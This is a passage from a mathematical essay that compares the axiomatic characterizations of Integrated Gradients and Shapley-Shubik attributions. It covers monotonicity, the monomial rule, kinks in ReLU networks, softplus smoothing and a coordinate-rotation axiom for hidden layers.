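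Young's earlier theorem applies to a model if we treat each feature as a member who joins by switching from its baseline value to its input value. In the running example, the models $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same outputs at all four corners of the unit square, so switching a feature has the same effect in both. Strong monotonicity therefore requires the same attributions for both, and symmetry gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$. IG violates this requirement because it gives $x_1$ a credit of 1/3 in the first model and 1/2 in the second.

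Monotonicity therefore supports either method, depending on whether a feature's effect means its slope throughout the box or the result of switching it. Both derivations also need only a weaker condition, that a feature's credit depend on its own effects. Young observed this about his 1982 proof, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) quotes his later description of the condition as "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition". In the IG theorem, monotonicity's inequality matters only in the step from polynomials to other smooth models.

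The two cases differ in how much symmetry they need. When features only switch on or off, it is enough that interchangeable features get equal credit. With gradual changes, this ordinary symmetry leaves both IG and Shapley-Shubik, and the axiom has to compare slopes across features. Economists have found other ways to make up the difference:

- Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, reports a theorem that he proved with Dov Monderer in 1988. For smooth games with infinitely many tiny players, ordinary symmetry, completeness and a form of monotonicity single out the Aumann-Shapley value, again without linearity. If each feature is a crowd of such players, symmetry can exchange a small part of one feature with a small part of another.
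- For goods that come in whole units, Albizuri, Díez and Sarachu (2014), in *Monotonicity and the Aumann–Shapley cost-sharing method in the discrete case*, combine monotonicity with a ban on merging or splitting, much like the condition that stops an investor from gaining by opening more accounts.

### Degrees and square metres

Symmetric monotonicity compares slopes that may be in different units. Suppose a model predicts a heating bill that rises by 2 euros per degree of indoor temperature and by 3 euros per square metre of floor area. The axiom requires that temperature get no more credit per degree than area gets per square metre. If area is measured in square feet instead, its slope is about 0.28 euros, so the axiom requires that temperature get at least as much credit per degree as area gets per square foot. IG meets both requirements because its attributions per unit convert in the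 same way as the slopes. The axiom is therefore consistent when the units change, but this does not justify comparing a degree with a square metre.

One repair is to measure each feature's progress as a fraction of its own change. The slope becomes $d_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and the axiom requires that $A_i(F)\le A_j(G)$ whenever this slope for $F$ and $i$ never exceeds the one for $G$ and $j$. The requirement no longer depends on units. With completeness and the rule for unchanged features, it singles out IG without linearity or dummy, by the argument used above for polynomials. But under this axiom, a tenth of the way from 15 to 20 degrees is comparable to a tenth of the way from 50 to 100 square metres. IG's straight-line path also moves all features through the same fraction of their change at the same time, so someone who doubts that choice of path has little reason to accept the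 repaired axiom.

Another objection applies even when the units match. The slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$ and the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ are the same function, $x_2^2$, so the axiom requires the same credit in both cases. But in $x_2^3/3$ the slope grows because $x_2$ itself grows, and no other feature contributes to the output. In $x_1x_2^2$ the slope in $x_1$ grows because the other feature grows, and credit for their joint output has to be divided between them. A supporter of Shapley-Shubik can reply that the two features in $x_1x_2^2$ should share credit equally because neither produces any output alone, and that a model with only one active feature is a poor guide to how credit should be shared.

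Comparing slopes makes most sense when the features are amounts of the same thing. *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) sets prices per unit of cargo at each destination. If delivering another tonne to one town never costs more than delivering it to a second, a higher price per tonne for the first town would be hard to defend. A model with twelve columns of monthly spending is similar because every slope is measured per euro.

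Proportionality makes sense in the same cases and is a weaker requirement. If a model depends only on the total of its features, its slope is the same in every feature, so symmetric monotonicity gives them all the same credit per unit, which is proportionality when the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity therefore implies proportionality, but the reverse does not hold. For example, someone can agree that investors in a common fund should earn the same return per euro without having a view on how credit should compare between features of two unrelated models.

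In return, symmetric monotonicity doesn't need ASI, unlike the proportionality theorem. This helps with grey-scale images, where ASI is hard to justify but slopes per unit of brightness are comparable. Xu and colleagues' objection to symmetry still applies, however, because symmetric monotonicity treats a pixel in the middle of a face and one in the corner of the background alike whenever their slopes match.

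## Monomials, smooth models and networks with kinks

The theorems based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity both fix the attributions of polynomials first and then extend them to other models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, turned the result for polynomials into an axiom. Their axiom divides the output of each monomial in proportion to the exponents:

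$$A_i(x,x',F)=\frac{m_i}{m_1+\dots+m_n}\,F(x)\quad\text{for}\quad F(y)=(y_1-x'_1)^{m_1}\cdots(y_n-x'_n)^{m_n}.$$

For $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline zero, the exponents are 1 and 2, which gives IG's split of $(1/3,\,2/3)$.

Their own example is $x_1^{100}x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$. The output rises from 0 to $2^{101}$. On the straight line both features equal $2t$, so the slope in $x_1$ is $100\,(2t)^{100}$ and IG gives $x_1$

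$$2\int_0^1100\,(2t)^{100}\,dt=\frac{100}{101}\,2^{101}.$$

The other feature gets 1/101 of the total. Shapley-Shubik gives half to each, because the output stays at zero until both features have switched.

Linearity extends the monomial rule to polynomials. To extend it to analytic models, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use Taylor polynomials, which match a model's derivatives at the baseline up to some order $l$. Their Taylor continuity axiom requires the polynomials' attributions to approach the model's attributions as $l$ grows. They conclude that IG is the only method for analytic models that satisfies linearity, the monomial rule and Taylor continuity. For $bx_1^2+c\sin x_2+d\,x_1x_2^2$ with baseline zero, IG gives the first feature all of the first term and a third of the last, and gives the second feature the rest.

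In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restated the theorem without linearity, although their summary of results still lists it. Linearity is necessary because a method could otherwise use IG for models with a single Taylor term and Shapley-Shubik for all others, and still satisfy the other two axioms wherever the Taylor series converges.

A more serious problem with the Taylor condition is that both papers assume an analytic model's Taylor polynomials converge to it throughout the box, which is often false. In the earlier credit model, the S-shaped curve that converts a borrower's score into a probability is analytic, but its Taylor series around the baseline score of $-2$ converges only within about 3.72 of that score. The borrower's score moves by 4. The probability changes by 0.76, while the term of degree 49 alone contributes about $-18$. IG divides each term in the ratio 3 to 1, so its attributions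 for the Taylor polynomials diverge too. IG therefore violates the axiom meant to characterize it, as does every other linear method that follows the monomial rule.

The theorem is easy to repair by replacing the Taylor polynomials with any sequence of polynomials whose slopes approach the model's uniformly on the box, and requiring the polynomials' attributions to approach the model's. Such polynomials exist for every model with continuous slopes, and IG satisfies the new condition. The repaired theorem also covers more models than the original.

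### Evidence or restatement?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that linearity and Taylor continuity, together with a method's attributions for monomials, determine the method completely. Any method with these two properties therefore has a uniqueness theorem whose remaining axiom lists its attributions for each monomial.

Shapley-Shubik has a similar characterization. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite a 1997 theorem by Michel Grabisch that uses pure interactions as building blocks. A pure interaction is a function that depends on a particular group of features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. The Shapley value is the only linear method that divides every pure interaction equally among the features in its group. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also use monomial rules to characterize several other methods, which score groups of features instead of single ones, and they think it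 unlikely that any one method is best.

The uniqueness in the monomial theorem therefore doesn't support IG. The monomial rule could still support it if people found the rule convincing before they knew which method it leads to. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that evaluating $x_1^{100}x_2$ means multiplying by $x_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2$ only once, and they call the equal split naive. The effects of small changes support their view, since lowering $x_1$ by 1% cuts the output by 63%, while lowering $x_2$ by 1% cuts it by 1%. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which supports the equal split.

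A better argument for the rule starts from a product of 101 different features, all equal to 2. They are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 1/101 of the credit. Suppose the first hundred are copies of one measurement. If a measurement's credit is the sum of the credits its copies would get as separate features, it gets 100/101. IG satisfies this condition by the chain rule, but Shapley-Shubik does not, because switching the measurement switches all hundred copies at once. This derivation does not assume the answer, but someone who thinks of credit as the effect of removing a measurement will object to treating its copies as separate features.

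Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, each combined with the other axioms in its theorem, also imply the monomial rule. The rule therefore gives no further reason to use IG to someone who already accepts one of those lists of axioms. It does help undecided readers judge what a list would commit them to, because most people can decide whether a 100 to 1 split is fair, while few have firm views about comparing slopes across unrelated models.

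A related complaint is that such an axiom applies to few models. According to Sun and Sundararajan, Friedman and Moulin found proportionality unnatural because it is a "partial domain axiom", which applies to only some of the problems a method has to handle. The monomial rule applies to even fewer models of practical interest, since people rarely train models with a single term.

### Which models the theorems cover

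For a multilinear function, in which no feature has a power above one, the monomial rule gives equal shares to all the features in a term. Shapley-Shubik gives the same shares, so the two methods agree on every such function, whatever the baseline and input. No axiom about multilinear functions alone can separate them. Sun and Sundararajan characterized the Aumann-Shapley method on this class without proportionality, but their result also characterizes Shapley-Shubik there.

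Restricting the class of models can therefore allow another method to satisfy the same axioms, because each axiom then constrains fewer models. As another example, Sun and Sundararajan report Redekop's observation that if marginal costs always increase, the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies all the axioms that otherwise single out Shapley-Shubik.

The theorems about IG involve three classes of models:

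- Continuously differentiable models have slopes everywhere, and the slopes vary continuously.
- Analytic models include networks whose only non-linear parts are smooth functions such as the sigmoid, softmax or swish. The square of a ReLU is continuously differentiable but not analytic.
- Networks with kinks combine finitely many analytic layers with layers that apply a ReLU to some values and pass the others through. They include networks that take maxima, because $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$, and so most of the standard image classifiers.

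The published results cover these classes as follows, with the Taylor condition corrected:

| Result | Smooth models | Networks with kinks |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of monotone path methods, from NDP | continuously differentiable | if almost every path spends no time on a kink |
| IG, from symmetry and ASI | analytic | wherever IG exists |
| IG, from proportionality | analytic | wherever IG exists |
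| IG, from symmetric monotonicity | analytic | wherever IG exists, with an added or modified axiom |
| IG, from the monomial rule | analytic, if the Taylor series converges | not covered |

The restriction to analytic models is stricter than necessary, because the proofs from proportionality and symmetric monotonicity approximate the slopes by polynomials, which works whenever the slopes are continuous.

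Models with kinks, such as ReLU networks, are harder to deal with. A weighted sum of smooth models is smooth, so linearity can't extend a result from smooth models to ReLU networks. Without some other link between the two classes, a method could equal IG on every smooth model and still give quite different attributions on the networks people use.

### Squeezing a kink between smooth models

NDP links smooth models to networks with kinks because, together with the shared axioms, it implies plain monotonicity, so a higher slope never means less credit per unit of change. The proofs for smooth models use polynomials whose slopes are within a small $\varepsilon$ of the model's. At a kink the slope jumps, and no continuous function can stay close to it on both sides. With monotonicity, it is enough to have one smooth model whose slope is never above the network's and another whose slope is never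 below it, because the network's credit per unit of change must lie between theirs.

An example is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1/2)$. Its slope in $x_1$ is 1 where $x_1>x_2$ and 0 where $x_1<x_2$. For a small width $\delta$, the lower model's slope in $x_1$ is 0 up to the diagonal, then rises steadily to 1 at $x_1-x_2=\delta$. The upper model's slope rises in the same way before the diagonal, from 0 at $x_1-x_2=-\delta$ to 1 at $x_1-x_2=0$.

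Both of these models are continuously differentiable, so IG's values for them are already established. On the straight line, $x_1-x_2$ equals $t/2$. The lower slope therefore climbs until $t=2\delta$ and stays at 1 afterwards, which makes its average $1-\delta$. The upper slope is 1 along the whole line. Hence

$$1-\delta\;\le\;A_1\;\le\;1 .$$

This holds for every small $\delta$, so $A_1=1$ and, by completeness, $A_2=0$. IG gives the same answer.

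Lundstrom and colleagues do this for whole networks. They show that a network with kinks is analytic on an open region that covers the box except for a set of volume zero. For a network whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, they assign the slope $-L$ to every point of that set. By a theorem of Baire, some sequence of continuous functions increases towards the slope, and they replace these functions with polynomials that stay slightly below it. Integrating each polynomial in $x_i$ gives a smooth model that they can compare with the network using NDP. Assigning $+L$ instead gives the bounds from above.

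The lower and upper bounds converge to the same number if the path spends no time in the exceptional set. For an average of path methods, almost every path in the distribution must meet this condition. The attributions for a ReLU network must then come from the same distribution over paths as those for smooth models.

Symmetric monotonicity needs an adjustment because it compares slopes, and a kinked model has points without any. One option is to add NDP and apply the same squeeze. The other, also due to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, is to compare the slopes of short chords (secants). Let $e_i$ be a step of one unit in feature $i$. The condition on the slopes becomes

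$$\frac{F(y+ze_i)-F(y)}{z}\;\le\;\frac{G(y+ze_j)-G(y)}{z}$$

at every point $y$ of the box, for all sufficiently small $z\neq0$. When it holds, the attribution per unit of change for feature $i$ in $F$ must not exceed the one for feature $j$ in $G$. Chords exist at kinks as well, so the axiom now covers networks. It also implies NDP, by the same comparison with the zero model as for smooth models. The two versions of the theorem therefore end with the same proof.

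### A line that runs along the kink

If the input moves from $(1,1/2)$ to $(1,1)$, the straight line from $(0,0)$ runs along the kink, where IG is undefined. The squeeze also fails at this input, because on the diagonal the lower model's slope is 0 and the upper model's is 1, however small $\delta$ is. The bounds therefore give only $0\le A_1\le1$.

The Clarke subdifferential, a set-valued slope, leads to the same range. For functions like these, its value at a kink contains the slopes on either side and all their weighted averages. For the maximum on the diagonal, it is the set of all pairs $(p,\,1-p)$ with $p$ between 0 and 1. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) shows that most functions used in applications obey a chain rule with this set, meaning that at almost every moment on a curve, each member gives the correct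 rate of change of the output. Completeness therefore holds for every choice of $p$ and cannot be used to choose between them.

If symmetry applied where IG does not exist, each feature would get 1/2 in this case, because the two are interchangeable and have equal values. Symmetry would still not determine every feature's credit for $\max(x_1+x_2,\,2x_3)$ with every feature going from 0 to 1. The line again follows a kink, and symmetry requires only that $x_1$ and $x_2$ get the same credit.

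One more axiom would settle both cases. It requires the attributions to change sign when baseline and input are exchanged, as they do for IG and Shapley-Shubik. Let $u$ be a weighted sum of the features that stays at zero along the line. Reflecting every feature about the midpoint of its range exchanges baseline and input but leaves the function $|u|$ unchanged. ASI then requires the attributions for $|u|$ to stay the same, while the new axiom requires them to change sign, so they must be zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=(|u|+u)/2$, each feature gets half its attribution for $u$. The attributions are therefore $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for the first maximum and $(1/2,\,1/2,\,1)$ for the second. This argument covers a single flat kink, but deep networks have more complicated ones.

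An input chosen at random almost never puts the whole line on a kink, but a photograph can. Many image classifiers use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and has a kink where the largest values are equal. In a large patch of uniform colour, such as an overexposed sky, all the neighbouring values are equal, and they stay equal along the whole line from a black baseline to the photograph.

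IG credits can also change abruptly when an input near a kink changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of $|x_1-x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$. If the input is $(1,1)$ with the second value raised very slightly, IG gives $x_1$ a credit of $-1$. If the second value is lowered slightly instead, the credit is $+1$. For smooth models, they prove a bound on such changes. If no slope in feature $i$ exceeds $M$ in size, the slopes change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feature's range has width $w$, then the feature's credit changes by at most $M+wL/2$ per unit of distance between inputs. The bound can be weak for a smooth model with a very sharp bend, because $L$ is large.

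### Replacing ReLU by softplus

In practice, programs compute slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time. The subdifferential of a ReLU at 0 is the interval from 0 to 1, and *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) describes programs as selecting one value from such sets. The selected value affects IG when the line runs along a kink. If that value is 0, writing the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ gives it all to $x_1$.

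A more principled way to handle kinks is to smooth them. The softplus function

$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}$$

is analytic and approaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ as $\alpha$ grows. Replacing every ReLU in a network by a softplus gives an analytic model, for which IG always exists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG for the softplus network converges to IG for the original one, under a condition on the line. Almost all of it must lie in a region where the original network is analytic near each point and the slopes of the softplus network converge to the original's. The slopes stay bounded as $\alpha$ grows, because a softplus is never steeper than 1, so convergence of the slopes along the line implies convergence of their averages.

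A calculation for the maximum at $(1,1)$ shows that the condition matters. The slope of $s_\alpha$ at 0 is 1/2, so the softplus network for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ has slopes $(1/2,\,1/2)$ along the whole diagonal, and IG gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$. Applying the ReLU twice doesn't change the function, because the first ReLU's output is never negative. In the corresponding softplus network, the inner softplus still has slope 1/2, but its output is $\ln 2/\alpha$ instead of 0, and the outer softplus has slope 2/3 at that value. The product is 1/3 for every $\alpha$, so IG gives $(1/3,\,2/3)$. With $n$ ReLUs in a row, the credit for $x_1$ is $1/(n+1)$.

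The same trick works on a function with no kink. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ equals $x_1-x_2$, so adding $x_2$ gives a network that computes $x_1$. The table compares four networks, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The last column uses automatic differentiation, taking the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0.

| Network | Function | IG | Softplus limit | Automatic differentiation |
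|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | undefined | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| the same, with the ReLU applied twice | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | undefined | (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_2$ | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| the same, with the first ReLU applied twice | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (5/6, 1/6) | (0, 1) |

These results are consistent with the softplus theorem, whose condition excludes all but the third network. For the maximum, the original slopes don't exist on the diagonal. In the last row they do exist, and IG is $(1,0)$, but the softplus slopes stay at $(5/6,\,1/6)$ instead of converging to them. The softplus limit can therefore differ from IG even when IG exists. The introduction to the 2025 paper omits the theorem's condition when it states that attributions for ReLU networks and their softplus approximations coincide.

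The limit can't define IG on kinks either. It depends on how someone wrote the network, which breaks implementation invariance, and in the last row it breaks the dummy axiom by giving 1/6 to a feature that the function ignores. Automatic differentiation does worse in the last two rows, where it gives that feature all of the attribution. Every pair of numbers in the table passes a common check on IG programs, which compares the sum of the attributions with the change in output.

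For any fixed $\alpha$, two softplus networks built from different ways of writing the maximum compute slightly different functions, so IG violates no axiom by giving them different attributions. An engineer who trains and deploys a softplus network can use its IG attributions without any of these difficulties.

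## Independence of the coordinate system

The axioms so far take the list of features as given, such as the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application, and the method divides the credit among them. Researchers who study the inside of a network often want to attribute a value in one hidden layer to the values in an earlier one, where the right list of features is much less obvious. A hidden layer's activation vector contains one number per neuron, but Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Local Interaction Basis* that neurons are the wrong units for interpretation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

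The neurons are only one of many possible coordinate systems for a layer's activations. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) looks for descriptions of a network that stay the same when one multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $R$ and the next layer's weights by $R^{-1}$. The two matrices cancel, so the later layers' outputs don't change.

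### The rotation axiom

This freedom is the motivation for an axiom in Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post of May 2024 from an AI safety organisation. Take the baseline to be zero and let $x$ be the activation vector. Rotate the coordinates so that $x$ lies along the first axis, with all axes at right angles and of unit length. The axiom requires that the first coordinate get the whole change in output and the others get zero. With $v=x/|x|$ for the direction of the activation and $u$ for any direction at right angles to it,

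$$A_v(F)=F(x)-F(0),\qquad A_u(F)=0 .$$

Apollo Research reasons that the other coordinates are zero in the new system, so they are inactive and cannot have influenced anything. The post adds this axiom to implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy (which it calls sensitivity), and concludes that only IG satisfies all five. Linearity already covers changes of coordinates in the layer whose values are being explained, because a rotated coordinate there is a weighted sum of the old ones. The new axiom covers changes of coordinates in the earlier layer.

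Suppose two neurons both have activation 1 and the later value is the running example, $x_1x_2^2$. Replace the neurons by their sum and their difference, whose directions are at right angles. The lengths of these directions don't matter because path methods don't depend on units. The activation vector becomes $(2,0)$, so the sum should get a credit of 1 and the difference a credit of 0. IG gives these credits because the difference is zero everywhere on its straight-line path.

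### The proof sketch and its gaps

Bushnaq and colleagues chose IG to measure how strongly features in adjacent layers interact, and gave its uniqueness as the reason. They take one layer's activations as the input, a feature of the next layer as the output and zero as the baseline. For the uniqueness claim they refer to the post, which has a proof sketch in two steps. The first cites Friedman for the claim that the four older axioms leave only averages of monotone path methods. The second uses a test model. Write $s=y\cdot v$ for the distance travelled in the direction of the activation, and $r$ for the distance of the point $y$ from the straight line. Up to a constant, the model is

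$$G(y)=s\,e^{-cr^2},\qquad c>0 .$$

According to the sketch, the average can contain only the straight line, because any other monotone path gives positive credit to some direction at right angles to $x$, and no monotone path gives negative credit that could cancel it.

The first step needs NDP, which is not among the five axioms. Without it, paths that double back satisfy the other four. The reason given for the second step is also faulty, since monotone paths do give negative credits when a model's output falls, and $G$ falls with distance from the line. With three or more neurons, even one of the perpendicular directions can get a negative credit.

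A more basic problem is that the axiom, taken literally, excludes none of the rival methods. In the rotated coordinates, only the first coordinate changes between baseline and activation. A monotone path must keep the others fixed, so it runs straight along the first axis. Rotating the coordinates and then applying Shapley-Shubik, or any other average of monotone path methods, therefore gives exactly the credits that the axiom requires.

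To have any effect, the axiom must apply to the original path. Keep the same curve $\gamma$ through the space of activations and only describe it in the new coordinates. The credit to a direction $w$ of unit length is then

$$A_w(F)=\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}(\gamma)\,d(\gamma\cdot w).$$

Lundstrom and colleagues convert paths between coordinate systems in a similar way when they move the baseline to zero in the proof of their NDP theorem, but they change each feature separately. The table shows the credit that the sum and the difference each receive for $x_1x_2^2$ under both readings.

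| Method | Applied afresh after the rotation | Original path carried along |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_1$ first | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| $x_2$ first | (1, 0) | (7/6, −1/6) |
| Shapley-Shubik | (1, 0) | (11/12, 1/12) |

On the path that moves $x_1$ first, both slopes are zero until $x_2$ starts to move. As $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ at 1, the slope in the direction of the sum is $(x_2^2+2x_2)/2$, which integrates to $2/3$. The remaining $1/3$ goes to the difference, which is zero at both ends of the path but not in between.

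### A repaired argument

Assume NDP, so that the method is an average of monotone path methods, and carry the paths along. A polynomial makes a simpler test model than the exponential. Pick a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$, write $q=y\cdot u$, and consider $sq^2$. Its slope in direction $u$ is $2sq$. Since $q$ is zero at both ends of the path, integration by parts gives

$$A_u=\int 2sq\,dq=\int s\,d(q^2)=-\int q^2\,ds .$$

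On a monotone path, each neuron's activation moves only from zero towards its final value, so $s$ rises whenever the path moves. The integral of $q^2$ is therefore positive unless $q$ is zero along the whole path, and the credit to $u$ is negative for every path that strays in that direction. No path gives $u$ positive credit, so averaging over paths cannot cancel the negative credit. Repeating the argument for each direction perpendicular to $v$ rules out every path except the straight line.

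The model $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)^2$ has the same form for the two neurons with activation 1. Each path that changes one activation at a time assigns the difference $x_1-x_2$ a credit of $-2/3$. Shapley-Shubik averages over these paths, so it also assigns $-2/3$, while IG assigns zero.

The exponential model in the post would also have worked. The credit to $v$ is $\int e^{-cr^2}ds$, which is less than the total change $|x|$ if the path leaves the line. By completeness, the credits to the other directions add up to the difference.

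In fact, once the axiom applies to the original method in this way, NDP is no longer necessary. If two models have the same slope in neuron $i$, their difference ignores that neuron. By linearity and dummy, the credit to neuron $i$ therefore depends only on that slope, and we can write it as

$$A_i(F)=T_i\!\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\right),$$

where $T_i$ is linear. For a path method, $T_i(g)$ is the integral of $g$ along the path with respect to neuron $i$. Carrying the method along means that the credit to a direction $w$ is $\sum_i w_iT_i(\partial F/\partial w)$, which agrees with the formula for paths.

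The axiom requires this to be zero for every $u$ at right angles to $v$ and every model. Any smooth function $g$ is the slope in direction $u$ of some model, so $\sum_i u_iT_i(g)=0$ for every $g$. The vector with entries $T_i(g)$ must then point along $v$, so it equals $m(g)\,v$ for some number $m(g)$. All the credit now goes to $v$, and completeness gives $m(\partial F/\partial v)=F(x)-F(0)$. Any $g$ is also the slope along $v$ of some model, which means that $m(g)$ is the integral of $g$ along the straight line from $0$ to $x$. Hence

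$$A_i(F)=v_i\int_0^{|x|}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}(\tau v)\,d\tau=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}(tx)\,dt ,$$

which is IG. The argument excludes looping paths as well, and it doesn't use Friedman's theorem.

Such a short proof suggests that most of the conclusion is already contained in the assumption. A supporter of Shapley-Shubik can accept the axiom as the post states it and apply the method afresh in each coordinate system without contradiction. The supporter only has to reject the idea that the choice of coordinates shouldn't matter.

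### Straight lines and axes

For IG, the two readings always agree under an invertible affine change of coordinates (an invertible linear mixing of the features plus a shift). They agree because such a change maps straight lines to straight lines and keeps the speed constant. Shapley-Shubik uses paths along the edges of a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. A change that only rescales, shifts or renames the features maps these edges to the edges of the new box, but a change that mixes features generally doesn't.

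This can alter the credit of a feature that nobody touched. Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature going from 0 to 1. IG and Shapley-Shubik both give each feature 1/3. Now record the sum and the difference of the first two features instead, and leave the third alone. The model becomes

$$\frac{x_3\,(\text{sum}^2-\text{difference}^2)}{4},$$

and the sum goes from 0 to 2 while the difference stays at 0. IG gives 2/3 to the sum and still gives 1/3 to $x_3$. Shapley-Shubik sees two features that are useless without each other and gives each of them half, so the credit of $x_3$ jumps from 1/3 to 1/2.

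IG and Shapley-Shubik agree on every multilinear function, and Sun and Sundararajan extend this to sums of a multilinear function and an additive one (a sum of single-variable functions). The product $x_1x_2x_3$ belongs to that class in the original coordinates but not in the new ones. Whether the two methods have to agree on a model can therefore depend on the coordinates used to record its inputs.

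IG is not independent of coordinates in general. A non-linear change of one feature's scale, such as from concentration to pH, can change IG's credits but not those of Shapley-Shubik. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves a similar invariance for Shapley measures of how much each variable contributes to an output's variance.

| Change of coordinates | IG | Shapley-Shubik |
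|---|---|---|
| New unit or zero point for a feature | unaffected | unaffected |
| Linear mixing of several features | consistent | generally inconsistent |
| Non-linear scale for a single feature | generally affected | unaffected |

No average of monotone path methods passes all three tests when several features change, because only the straight-line path passes the second test, and the coordinate change in the third bends that line. To use IG, we need to know which paths are straight, whereas Shapley-Shubik requires knowing which directions are features. The case for IG is therefore strongest where the choice of axes is arbitrary but equal steps along a line are meaningful.

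### Tables and photographs

In tabular data, the axes usually have meanings of their own, so nobody would rotate age into income. A borrower who asks how missed payments affected a credit score wants an answer about missed payments. A method that relies on the columns has no obvious defect here, and IG's ability to handle mixtures of age and income matters little if no one uses such mixtures.

But independence of linear mixing is an advantage when some columns have equally good substitutes. For example, a hospital can record systolic and diastolic blood pressure, or diastolic pressure and the gap between the two. Suppose the baseline is 120 over 80 and the patient has 170 over 125. With the first pair of columns, Shapley-Shubik evaluates the model at 120 over 125, which is impossible because systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. With the second pair, it evaluates the model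 at 165 over 125. As a result, the patient's age can get different credit depending on which pair is used, even though the patient, the baseline and the predictions are the same.

Pixels lie in between. Each has a location, which a heat map needs, but a single pixel rarely means anything by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and looked for directions in each layer that matter to the next. They found that one direction per layer, including one in the space of pixels, accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles. The direction in pixel space is a weighted pattern over the whole picture, and someone might reasonably want credits for such patterns as well as for pixels.

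IG can compute credits for both pixels and patterns from the same sequence of dimmed photographs. Shapley-Shubik computes pixel credits from pictures with some pixels blacked out, and pattern credits from pictures with some patterns removed. The network may react quite differently to these two sets of pictures.

A change of coordinates has to apply to the baseline as well as the input. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) repeats an experiment that adds the same offset to every pixel and adjusts the first layer to cancel it. IG's heat map stayed the same with a black baseline, which shifted with the offset, but changed with a baseline fixed at zero. Adding the offset to the zero baseline removed the difference.

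### Hidden activations

The axiom is most plausible for hidden layers. The next layer applies a weight matrix to the activations, and such a matrix can act equally well on neurons or on rotated coordinates. But the neuron axes are not completely arbitrary, because the activations are produced by applying a ReLU to each neuron separately, not to each rotated coordinate.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ from activations $(2,1)$. IG gives $(2,-1)$, the two terms of the sum. Shapley-Shubik gives $(3/2,-1/2)$, because $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ is zero. The Shapley-Shubik answer contains useful information about the threshold if the two neurons are real components that could fail separately, but it is hard to see why that threshold should count if they only reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates for the layer.

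IG also takes very little compute here. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the bias as an extra activation with the constant value 1, so the zero baseline sets it to 0 too. A ReLU layer then has constant slopes along the line from zero to the actual activation, and the integral reduces to the slope at that activation times the activation. They use the same shortcut as an approximation for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

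Shapley-Shubik is awkward to use in rotated coordinates. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses an orthogonal matrix to turn hidden activations into concepts. This matrix factors out of the formula for the other attribution methods in the paper, but not for the Shapley value. The paper therefore computes Shapley values for groups of the original activations, then redistributes them to the concepts by a separate rule.

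Apollo Research justifies the axiom by saying that an inactive coordinate can't influence anything. This reason is less convincing when the hidden activations come from a changing input. A non-linear layer generally turns a straight line in the input into a curve, and *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) defines IG for a hidden layer along that curve, as conductance does. In the earlier example of conductance, the second neuron is active only between the two end points, so the rotation axiom requires it to get zero credit, but its conductance is $-2/3$. The axiom is reasonable for studying a layer by itself, but it conflicts with following the input through the network.

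The axiom is also in tension with Apollo Research's use for it. In the discussion under the post, a team member explains that for a single input, the relevant direction is always trivially the activation vector itself. Every input would then have its own feature, which is useless for understanding how a network reuses a small set of directions. So the team looked for one set of directions that works across many inputs. But once found, these directions are supposed to mean something, so the argument that the axes are arbitrary no longer counts against Shapley-Shubik.

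The rotation axiom matters most while researchers are still comparing candidate coordinate systems and want a measure that doesn't favour one in advance. Even then, it is narrower than they need, because it covers only rotations and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues also stretches some directions more than others. IG is consistent under both rotation and stretching.

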